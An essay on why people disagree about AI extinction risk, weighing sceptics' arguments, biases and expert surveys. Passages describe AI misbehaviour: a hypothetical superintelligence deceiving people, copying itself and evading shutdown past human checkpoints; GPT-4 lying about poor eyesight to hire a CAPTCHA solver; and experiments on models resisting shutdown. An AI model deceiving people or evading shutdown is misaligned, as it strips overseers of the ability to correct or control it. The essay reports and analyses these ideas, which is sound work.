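In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013 and reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, when he was young. He thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should simply believe the professors.

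Scott Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for admitting that an argument makes complete sense and still refusing to change one's mind. He defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument is no evidence either way, and the listener should keep their prior.

A convincing argument is usually evidence for a claim, but the claim can still be unlikely. Imagine 1,000 alarming claims, of which 10 are true, so each has a prior probability of 1 percent. Suppose convincing arguments exist for 90 percent of the true claims and 30 percent of the false ones. Then 9 true claims and 297 false ones have convincing arguments, so a claim with a convincing argument has a 9 in 306 chance of being true, or about 3 percent. A person who hears the case for an AI catastrophe, can't find a flaw and still thinks it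 is probably wrong may therefore be reasoning well.

This would excuse much of the gap in belief, but a 3 percent chance of extinction is far from negligible, since with 8 billion people it amounts to 240 million expected deaths. The result also depends heavily on the prior, which the calculation doesn't supply. The same argument raises a prior of 10 percent to 25 percent, but a prior of one in a million to only three in a million. Some of the evidence about AI comes from experiments, and a person should weigh it separately from the argument.

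Alexander limits the idea to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. It therefore suits a voter or a politician better than a machine learning researcher, who should be able to find any flaw in an argument. He also thinks people without this defence are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are the only ones who can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

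Deferring to academics gives little reassurance about AI. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. According to *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), Alexander's own estimates of the chance of extinction range from one in five to one in three.

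### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

Alexander's essay also mentions Pascal's mugging, a puzzle he had never heard anyone solve. In one version, a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use magic powers to save 10<sup>15</sup> lives in return. If you put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in a trillion, the expected benefit is 1,000 lives. That is better than any charity can offer for $10, so apparently you should pay. If you hesitate, he can promise to save more lives.

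Almost everyone would refuse, and one good reason is that the probability is so hard to estimate. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-trillion chance from a one-in-10<sup>18</sup> chance, but the expected benefit is 1,000 lives in the first case and a thousandth of a life in the second.

Bostrom claims that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. This claim has a similar weakness, because a donor can't know whether a safety project reduces the risk by that much or by only a thousandth of that. The project might even raise the risk, for example by attracting more money to AI.

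Thorstad has also argued that the stakes are smaller than they look, because people who survive this century still have to survive the later ones. Suppose every century brings a 20 percent risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive 4 more centuries on average (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ...). Removing all the risk from this century raises the average to 5. If the risk is 1 percent per century, removing this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 100. Either way, the gain is one century's worth of lives, which on Bostrom's assumptions is about a billion rather than 10<sup>16</sup>.

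The usual answer is that this century may be unusually dangerous. If people get through it and the risk then falls close to zero, perhaps because well-aligned AI helps prevent other disasters, the larger figure is possible again. But for humanity to expect another billion years, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century.

These are good reasons to give AI risk low priority if the probability is minute, but they have much less force at 3 percent. A programme that cut the risk of extinction from 3 percent to 2.9 percent would save an expected 8 million people now alive, without counting future generations. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than 3 percent. A given programme might not work, but the same is true of many things governments pay for.

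### Estimates that nobody can check

Thorstad also doubts that estimating the probability makes sense at all. A probability of one in five million, which he once suggested, would mean 1,600 expected deaths, while 3 percent would mean 240 million. When serious people's estimates can differ by a factor of 150,000, it is fair to ask whether they measure anything. Even Carlsmith's careful estimate comes from multiplying six probabilities based on his personal judgement.

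*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, suggests that human extinction is hard to forecast because it would require events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, so forecasters have no run of similar cases to count. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, the journalist Josh Marshall says AI researchers are putting probabilities on things they have no framework for, and compares this to late-night talk in a student dormitory. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*).

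But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is tiny. Marshall doesn't think people should laugh off the warnings. In *p(doom)*, an essay named after the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that nobody can precisely estimate the danger from synthetic biology either, and that this is no reason to skip precautions.

Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on such estimates, who says that a probability matters only as far as it affects a decision. Suppose a government would require outside testing of powerful models if the risk were above 0.1 percent, and would halt their development only if it were above 20 percent. An official who put the risk at 1 percent and another who put it at 10 percent would agree on what to do without having to settle who is right. People who doubt the numbers can therefore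 reasonably decline to commit to a figure, but their doubt doesn't justify doing nothing.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a more specific reason for calm. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. They mean the comparison as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

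Their prediction depends on distinguishing three stages that people often treat as one. In slides on the essay, Narayanan illustrates them with language models. The model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is an innovation, meaning a product people can use. Diffusion comes last, as individuals start to make simple apps with the editor and gradually change how they work. The stages move at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to lag decades behind technical ability in fields where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital won't let a program prescribe drugs just because it passed a medical exam. Exams are also poor predictors of economic impact, because they measure progress in methods rather than the usefulness of products.

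If that is right, people will have time to find and fix failures by fairly ordinary means. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main defence against catastrophes. In a follow-up from May 2025, they argued that no threshold of ability will bring sudden effects. According to a course page at Aalborg University, Denmark could mostly adapt its existing rules if AI is normal but might need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

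This argument could justify all three gaps. Someone who accepts it will think loss of control unlikely, rank it below more familiar problems, and prefer gradual regulation to emergency measures. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is so, it doesn't show that the essay is wrong.

A better reply is that slow adoption by customers may not delay the danger. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model works, long before any hospital approves it. A system can also harm outsiders who never adopted it, as happened when AI models attacked Hugging Face. Slow diffusion limits how quickly people delegate tasks to AI, but the worry about misaligned systems is partly that they would take actions nobody assigned to them.

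Progress in AI has also been faster than many doubters expected. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) reviews some of their predictions. By 2022, Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after one was added to two. Alexander thought larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker doubted it. In 2023, Pinker noted that AI still couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and said "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, and in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

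Doubters who were confident because they expected slow progress should therefore change their estimates, in some cases by a lot. If someone once gave powerful AI a 5 percent chance of arriving in time to matter and now gives it 80 percent, their estimate of catastrophe should rise 16-fold unless something else has changed too.

Pinker has another argument that these results don't refute. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. A mathematician can solve Navier–Stokes by thinking, but finding out how a new virus spreads requires observation. Alexander replies that the models which are best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and at forecasting politics, so it makes sense to call some models more intelligent than others. He also sees no good argument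 that progress will stop at or just below the human level. Both points can be true. Needing experiments would slow a superhuman system down, though it might still run them much faster than people do.

### Human error and chances to intervene

Sceptics often make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, where they have little room to spell it out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt three common arguments premise by premise and judged each one. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so the verdicts don't come from a wholly neutral group.)

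The argument from human frailty is that AI becomes dangerous only through familiar human failings such as carelessness, greed and believing the hype. If so, people can prevent a catastrophe by guarding against those failings, as they should anyway, without spending much on studying superintelligence. For example, a bank that requires a person to approve large transfers protects itself from both reckless employees and faulty AI agents.

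Swoboda and colleagues agree that such measures would reduce many serious risks, but they doubt that every catastrophe requires a human failing. Several researchers could each do something sensible, and the results could be dangerous in combination. A defender could call the failure to foresee the combination a human failing, but then every technological disaster would count as human error, and the argument would give no guidance on what to do. Researchers may still have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. The argument therefore supports working on human error but does not justify neglecting other sources of risk, so it excuses at most a small part of the gaps in priority and action.

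According to the argument from checkpoints, a superintelligent machine could be dangerous, but people will have several chances to stop it. They can decide not to build it, keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, refuse to automate the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off if it misbehaves. Pinker wrote in a 2018 book that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

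Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, deceive people into helping it, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to shut it down. They consider the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system before they finish building it and then agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company paused. By late 2026 the record was slightly better, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed work on a model for security reasons.

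The reply to the later checkpoints assumes a machine far better than people at nearly everything. Weaker systems may try similar things and get caught before anyone builds such a machine. *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as a reason for growing optimism. The post notes that people in AI safety have long feared a sudden jump from harmless systems to lethal ones, which would leave no time to respond.

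Several checkpoints are more reassuring if they are unlikely to fail together. If a dangerous system had an independent 50 percent chance of getting past each of five checkpoints, it would get past all of them only about 3 percent of the time. But a system that hides its aims well enough to get past one may get past the rest in the same way, and the risk could then be close to 50 percent. The argument can justify a lower probability of catastrophe but not inaction, because somebody has to be watching at the checkpoints and ready to act.

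### Distraction from present harms

The third argument is that talk of extinction distracts from the damage AI does now. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. Thorstad argued in a 2024 blog post, which Swoboda and colleagues summarise, that companies talk about existential risk to look responsible, which takes pressure off them to fix the harm they already cause. He also argued that politicians use such talk to distract from their own failures.

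Even if concern about an AI catastrophe distracts from other problems, that has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is. A fire drill may distract a school from its leaking roof, but that isn't evidence about the chance of a fire. At most, the distraction argument justifies giving AI risk a lower priority.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that warnings about extinction distract from present harms lacks empirical support. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings about extinction. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one about catastrophic risks. Funding for AI ethics organisations has also continued. In an experiment, reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about present harms.

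They do acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want companies to focus on cleaning training data, which someone worried about loss of control might think useless. But many measures serve both purposes. Requiring companies to let outsiders test their models would help catch both discrimination and attempts to avoid shutdown.

### Marcus's reply to the extinction warnings

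After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, answered that viewers needn't worry about that scenario. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that many people at the AI companies really believe what Coxon said. But he thinks they are experts in building AI who know very little about how wars work.

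Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. Even if superintelligent machines were trying to, he says, somebody would still have to explain how they could kill every person. He thinks nobody has done this well. He calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 bestseller by Yudkowsky and Soares, the best attempt so far, but finds it weak on this point. In *p(doom)*, he notes that Covid killed about one person in a thousand, and doubts that even a nuclear war would reach every part of the Earth.

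People who worry about AI often reply that you can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat you. The comparison is limited because a chess champion starts with as many pieces as you do, while an AI system would start with far fewer resources than humanity. Marcus himself gave a stronger reply in the earlier essay, where he wrote that his failure to think of a convincing scenario doesn't mean there isn't one, since people had also failed to imagine aeroplanes and nuclear weapons.

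Marcus's argument also covers only extinction. Humans' genetic diversity and global spread make them hard to wipe out, but wouldn't obviously stop AI from taking control of them. A reader persuaded by him still needs a separate reason to think disempowerment is unlikely.

The disagreement about extinction is narrower than his title suggests. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within a decade is compatible with thinking that humanity will probably survive. Marcus raised his own estimate to "maybe 3%" in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically* (July 2025), from a level he had considered vanishingly small, after watching Elon Musk's company lose control of what its chatbot Grok said while Musk talked of building billions of robots.

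Marcus also argues that a decade of warnings has made the AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time somebody predicts extinction. If he is right, some campaigning has backfired, and even people who think the risk is high would be sensible to do less of it. But he doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment, and Swoboda and colleagues' point about ChatGPT applies here too.

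Despite his low estimate, he asked for audits, legal liability and international treaties in the July 2025 essay. Similarly, Robbins notes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, although Alexander thinks it has a substantial chance of killing everyone and Pinker finds most such scenarios preposterous.

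## The view that the worried are the biased ones

Sceptics can also use psychology, suggesting that people worry about AI because it makes them feel important, or because of their friends and films about killer robots. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, a writer with a background in mathematics and computer science described three biases behind their own former belief in the danger. After noticing them, the writer became much more sceptical and stopped thinking of AI safety as a good career.

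### Meaning, large numbers and language

The writer's skills already offered money, enjoyment and respect, but not cosmic significance. If AI might wipe out humanity, a programmer's work could decide whether the universe ends up lifeless or full of happiness. The writer admits it would be nice if this were true, and calls it "fertile ground for motivated reasoning".

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, makes a similar complaint. He quotes Bostrom's image of future happiness as teardrops of joy that could fill the Earth's oceans every second, and remarks that this is a lot to put on a 20-year-old developer. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) still recommended the talk.

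The evidence that a wish for significance causes the worry is mostly anecdotal. The psychologist Matthew Billet told DW that people can tolerate distressing threats better if they believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. That suggests the belief can be comforting, but it doesn't show that people hold it for comfort. Bengio didn't describe his change of mind as comforting. A wish for significance could also lead someone to build AI in the hope of curing diseases.

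The second bias is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they already have in mind. People write the size of the future as a power of ten but probabilities as percentages. Writing 10<sup>16</sup> lives is easy, but a percentage with 20 zeros after the decimal point looks absurd, so people choose a larger probability. As in Pascal's mugging, that choice can determine whether the expected benefit is enormous or negligible.

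Psychologists have reproduced anchoring many times, so this explanation is better supported than the first. But it applies to people who rely on huge stakes and tiny probabilities, and barely applies to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent after reading about current models. The writer also suggests that AI safety work may have less than a 10<sup>−50</sup> chance of being effective, but admits that the argument for this is a rough draft. Exponents make it as easy to write a probability that is far too small as a future population that is far too large.

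The third bias is in the language. A "self-driving car" sounds like a careful chauffeur, while the writer's alternative, a "pre-driven car", sounds like a machine that follows its manufacturer's rules and fails when something unexpected happens. The writer had found no argument for AI risk that stayed convincing after being reworded this way. The theorems about shutdown do stay convincing, because they concern states, rewards and choices, though their assumptions can be disputed.

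Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of anthropomorphic language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions. In one, nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading one version. The wording made little or no difference to almost all of their answers, including those on whether people might lose control of AI.

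Another 97 people read openly alarming articles. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, though the safety testing result is less secure because the questions before and after were different. The results on loss of control were inconclusive. These readers also described a chatbot in more human terms after reading, so describing AI this way may be partly a consequence of alarm. The study counts against the idea that changing the vocabulary would quickly calm people down, but one reading session can't rule out an effect from years of such language.

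### Communities that share the conclusion

Many of the most worried people know one another. According to Lawfare, the writer Adam Becker describes them as a loose community, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area, that mixes analytic philosophy with science fiction. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport suspects that ChatGPT caused a subtle shift in this community, where people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* someone built a superintelligence began to ask what would happen *when* someone did.

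A community can consist mostly of believers even if its argument persuades few people. Suppose 10,000 people read the case for AI risk and 500 find it convincing. If 200 of those 500 join a discussion group, along with 95 of the other 9,500, about 68 percent of the group will be convinced, although only 5 percent of readers were. A newcomer who judges the argument's strength by the share of believers in the group will be badly misled.

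Self-selection of this kind almost certainly happens, as it does among theologians and vegetarians. It is a weaker explanation for the widespread concern in the 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, because the organisers didn't recruit them from these communities. Worried researchers may still have been more willing to reply.

A group may also make its members more afraid. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* recounts how a user of Yudkowsky's website, LessWrong, imagined a future AI torturing everyone who hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and said the idea had given several members nightmares and nervous breakdowns. This is an anecdote about an unusual idea, and the article adds that a member of an odd online community can still be a serious thinker.

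### Apocalypses and robots

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) compares predictions of AI doom with religious stories about the end of the world. In such stories, a prophet gives a warning, a time of suffering follows, and then humanity's survival is uncertain. Cegłowski thinks the similarity goes further, because a superintelligence would resemble a god and believers hope it will make them immortal.

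The resemblance between warnings about AI and apocalyptic stories is weak evidence of bias, because any account of a real catastrophe is also likely to include a warning, a worsening situation and a crisis. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy accepts that people find apocalypses fascinating, but points out that this has little to do with why climate scientists expect catastrophic events. He thinks it is probably too soon to say whether the experts who fear AI are responding to good evidence.

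Apocalyptic belief is common. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, Billet and colleagues found that nearly a third of 1,409 Americans expected the world to end within their lifetimes. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks from things such as climate change and new technology, and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought God controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. So apocalyptic belief could make someone more or less willing to act on AI. The fear may also come before the belief, because someone who has come to fear AI or climate change will naturally say that humans may soon end the world.

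Robot fiction might matter because it makes a takeover easy to imagine. In the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", first performed in 1921, robots kill almost everyone. *Great Expectations?*, a study of attitudes to social robots, notes that people worry about robots replacing them and escaping their control, and that these fears match typical science-fiction plots. But writers also choose plots that play on fears people already have. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces modern catastrophe stories to nuclear war, which was a real danger as well as a subject for films.

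Experiments on whether fiction changes beliefs have had mixed results. *Can science fiction engagement predict identification with all humanity?* cites many studies in which stories shifted attitudes. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) asked 37 people about conspiracy theories after they watched an episode of *The X-Files* and 41 others before they watched it. Those who had already seen the episode were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies. With groups that small, the study would probably have missed any effect below about 0.6 standard deviations, and one episode is weak evidence about the effect of a lifetime of films.

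### Fiction as an explanation for everything

Sceptics attribute fear of AI to science fiction, but worried people also use it to explain why others laugh at the danger. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Pinker calls the takeover scenario the "Robopocalypse" and notes that people usually illustrate it with stills from the *Terminator* films. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues instead that AI companies mostly escape scrutiny because their plan to build a superintelligence sounds ludicrous. Hanna and Bender (2025) devoted a podcast episode to science fiction's influence on AI's enthusiasts.

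Worried people also write fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about how a disaster might happen, although Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that they present it only as an example.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a film about a robot takeover or an equally tense film about something else. A week later, everyone would read the same sober argument about loss of control, rate its quality and estimate the risk. If fiction causes fear, the people who saw the robot film should give higher risk estimates. If it causes dismissal, they should rate both the argument and the risk lower. The researchers would also need to look at the spread of answers, because the average might not change if the film frightened half of the viewers and amused the other half.

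### Status anxiety among the clever

In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) observes that the people most convinced that superintelligence is coming also tend to be convinced that they are the smartest people around. He thinks clever people overestimate how much cleverness matters and therefore fear a cleverer rival. He compares this to being good at drawing two-by-two diagrams and worrying that somebody will discover one that destroys the world.

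According to *The Fourth Humiliation*, after the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter heard a program compose beautiful music in the style of famous composers, he told a room of Google engineers that it terrified him. If computers became smarter than people, he said, we would be "relics, left in the dust". People who earn their living with words may also have material reasons for anxiety. *Practicing my handwriting in 1439* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that AI will reduce their status and earnings.

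In a survey described in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano found that lonelier and more neurotic Americans took a less favourable view of AI's large-scale impact, while people with better social health, which included self-esteem, took a more favourable one. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the survey covered 402 people in June 2023, and that most of them disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". The survey didn't compare people who pride themselves on their intelligence with people who don't, so it can't test Rao's idea.

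Status anxiety could also produce the opposite belief. A novelist who dreads competition from machines might exaggerate their powers or insist that they only shuffle other people's sentences. Since status anxiety could explain either reaction, it isn't much use as an explanation until someone can predict who will react in which way.

### The industry-hype explanation

After Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026) that the AI industry itself had imposed the extinction story. He found it odd that a junior researcher's posts had caused such a panic when Bostrom, Hawking and others had said similar things for years. In his view, technology companies have long promoted the myth that brilliant men create inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and that nobody can stop technical progress. As a result,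 he argued, the public has learned to defer to these companies, and interviewers respond to their warnings with shock instead of asking what they are based on.

Companies do have a motive to exaggerate. Salon (2026) explains that a share is a claim on a company's future earnings, so investors pay far more for a company they expect to grow. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $1 billion next year and investors want a 10 percent return. The company is worth $10 billion if the payments never grow, and $20 billion if they grow by 5 percent a year forever. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng notes that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world sounds as if it must be worth a lot. A promise to cure cancer would support a high share price at least as well. Ng adds that alarm can also persuade governments to burden a company's competitors with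 regulation.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) provides the most concrete evidence. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 describes how the model hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to have poor eyesight. The document leaves out that researchers had told the model to hire someone, given it an account, a credit card and a false name, and reminded it halfway through that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model did invent the excuse, but anyone who knew only OpenAI's version would think it had acted far more independently than it had.

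One misleading story doesn't show that the industry created the fear. Turing and Good warned about intelligent machines decades before these companies existed, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic was founded. Ball also says the companies now seem to believe their own myth, which would make them mistaken rather than cynical. Reports of employees' private fears are hard to explain as advertising, though people can sincerely believe something that profits their employer. Ball says his real objection is to how the industry frames the debate, not to its numbers. That objection may be a good reason for journalists to ask harder questions, but it doesn't show whether Hubinger's 10 percent is too high.

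### What a motive can and cannot show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a claim is false because of why someone believes it. A surgeon who earns money from operations may still be right that a patient needs one. After listing the motives for alarm, Ng concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance matter most.

A motive does affect how much weight someone's word deserves. Suppose you put the risk at 10 percent, and an expert would warn you 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. Her warning should raise your estimate to about 31 percent. If you then learn that she is paid to give warnings and would do so 80 percent of the time either way, your estimate should return to 10 percent. It shouldn't fall further, because you have lost a reason to believe her without gaining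 a reason to think she is wrong, and you would still need to answer any argument she gave.

The same applies to explanations of doubt. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, suggests that AI companies are moving ahead recklessly because they fear missing out and are reluctant to abandon money already spent. It also says it can't comfortably judge whether superintelligence would kill everyone, though whether the companies are reckless depends largely on that question.

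Cegłowski defends judging a movement from the outside. If people in robes come to your door and make an irrefutable case that a UFO is on its way, he says, you should still notice the robes. This is sensible for someone who can't assess the argument, and it resembles Scott Alexander's reason for trusting professors over cranks. But the same talk opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, and they dealt with this bizarre apocalyptic fear by doing the calculation. Cegłowski could fairly reply that they understood nuclear reactions much better than anyone understood intelligence. In 2016 he called AI risk "completely inaccessible to experiment", but researchers have since tested whether models resist shutdown, so outsiders can now consider experimental evidence as well as what the movement looks like.

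### Evidence that would reveal bias on either side

A good test for bias has to be able to detect it in both worried people and sceptics, and scoring their predictions can do this. If worried people are biased towards alarm, they should repeatedly forecast more dangerous incidents than occur, and complacent sceptics should forecast too few. Cowen has challenged worried people to make forecasts that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, answers that the investment advice he has had from them was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off well. This is some evidence for their judgement about AI's progress, but investment returns can't test the prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to collect.

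Another test is whether people hold matching arguments to the same standard. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* came close to this by giving AI experts one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about preventing the misuse of AI. None of the passages argued that the danger was small, so this design can compare experts' reactions to different warnings but not to opposing arguments. A fuller test would describe two experiments with the same flawed method, one finding that a model resists shutdown and the other that it complies. Readers would rate the method before and after seeing the result. Some change in their ratings might be reasonable, since a surprising result can be a sign of a faulty method. But if worried readers noticed the flaw only when the model complied, or sceptics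 only when it resisted, they would probably be judging the method by its result.

Researchers could also check whether beliefs vary with personal stakes when the evidence is the same. Two engineers who do the same job may own very different amounts of company stock because one joined a few months earlier. If the engineers with more stock were consistently calmer about the risk, money would be a likely reason. To test the worried side, researchers could compare people who narrowly won a grant to work on AI safety with people who narrowly missed one. The winners would soon know more about the subject, so researchers should give both groups the same new evidence and measure how far each person's estimate of the risk moves.

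## Why experts who hear the same arguments still disagree

AI researchers have similar training and publish at the same conferences, but their estimates of the risk vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90 percent of answers to the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment ran from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers pulled the mean far above the median of 5 percent.

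More recent surveys suggest that concern has grown, but not that researchers agree. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, the median risk estimate was at least 10 percent. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could support that policy whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. The surveys may also have reached different kinds of researchers, so they don't prove that individuals changed their minds. Repeats of a single survey would be better evidence. Katja Grace has run the survey behind the 2023 figures four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

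*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* also posed the 2023 question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their answers averaged about 10 percent. This doesn't settle the matter, because the models learned from much the same human writing. Their answers are closer to one rough summary of what people have published than to 241 separate opinions.

Researchers who doubt the danger might not know the argument for it, might be avoiding an unwelcome conclusion, or might have a different understanding of how AI and the world work. If ignorance is the main cause, explaining the argument should reduce the disagreement. If the main cause is a different understanding of the world, sceptics should be able to state the argument correctly and still reject it. Avoiding an unwelcome conclusion is a form of bias, which is harder to detect because a biased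 person can also understand the argument.

### What researchers know about AI safety

The best evidence for ignorance as an explanation comes from Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

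The experts' answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

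Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name, and 33 percent said the same of the alignment problem. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure counts only the people who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it.

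Field suggests that doubt may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Squaring the correlation shows that familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers.

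Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ignorance causes doubt. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers are worried, and that reading about AI safety never changes anyone's mind. If 20 of the 40 worried researchers and 10 of the other 60 read about it, two-thirds of the 30 who know the subject will be worried, compared with 29 percent of the 70 who don't. A survey would show a correlation between knowledge and worry, even though reading hadn't made anyone worried.

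Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning and engineering. Sceptics could therefore argue that if low familiarity with safety research explains doubt, low familiarity with machine learning might equally explain worry.

A closer look at the average ratings suggests that the groups disagreed about more than vocabulary:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
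|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last statement is close to instrumental convergence, and the three groups rated it almost the same. Just over half of all respondents agreed with it, so many must have accepted the idea without knowing the term. The groups differed much more on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system. They seem to disagree about how controllable AI is, and teaching the academics a new term probably wouldn't change that.

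The safety researchers' averages are unreliable, however. All nine averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, rounded), so they probably come from only seven people. Most of the safety researchers surveyed were also in the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's work, so they are likely to be more worried than safety researchers in general.

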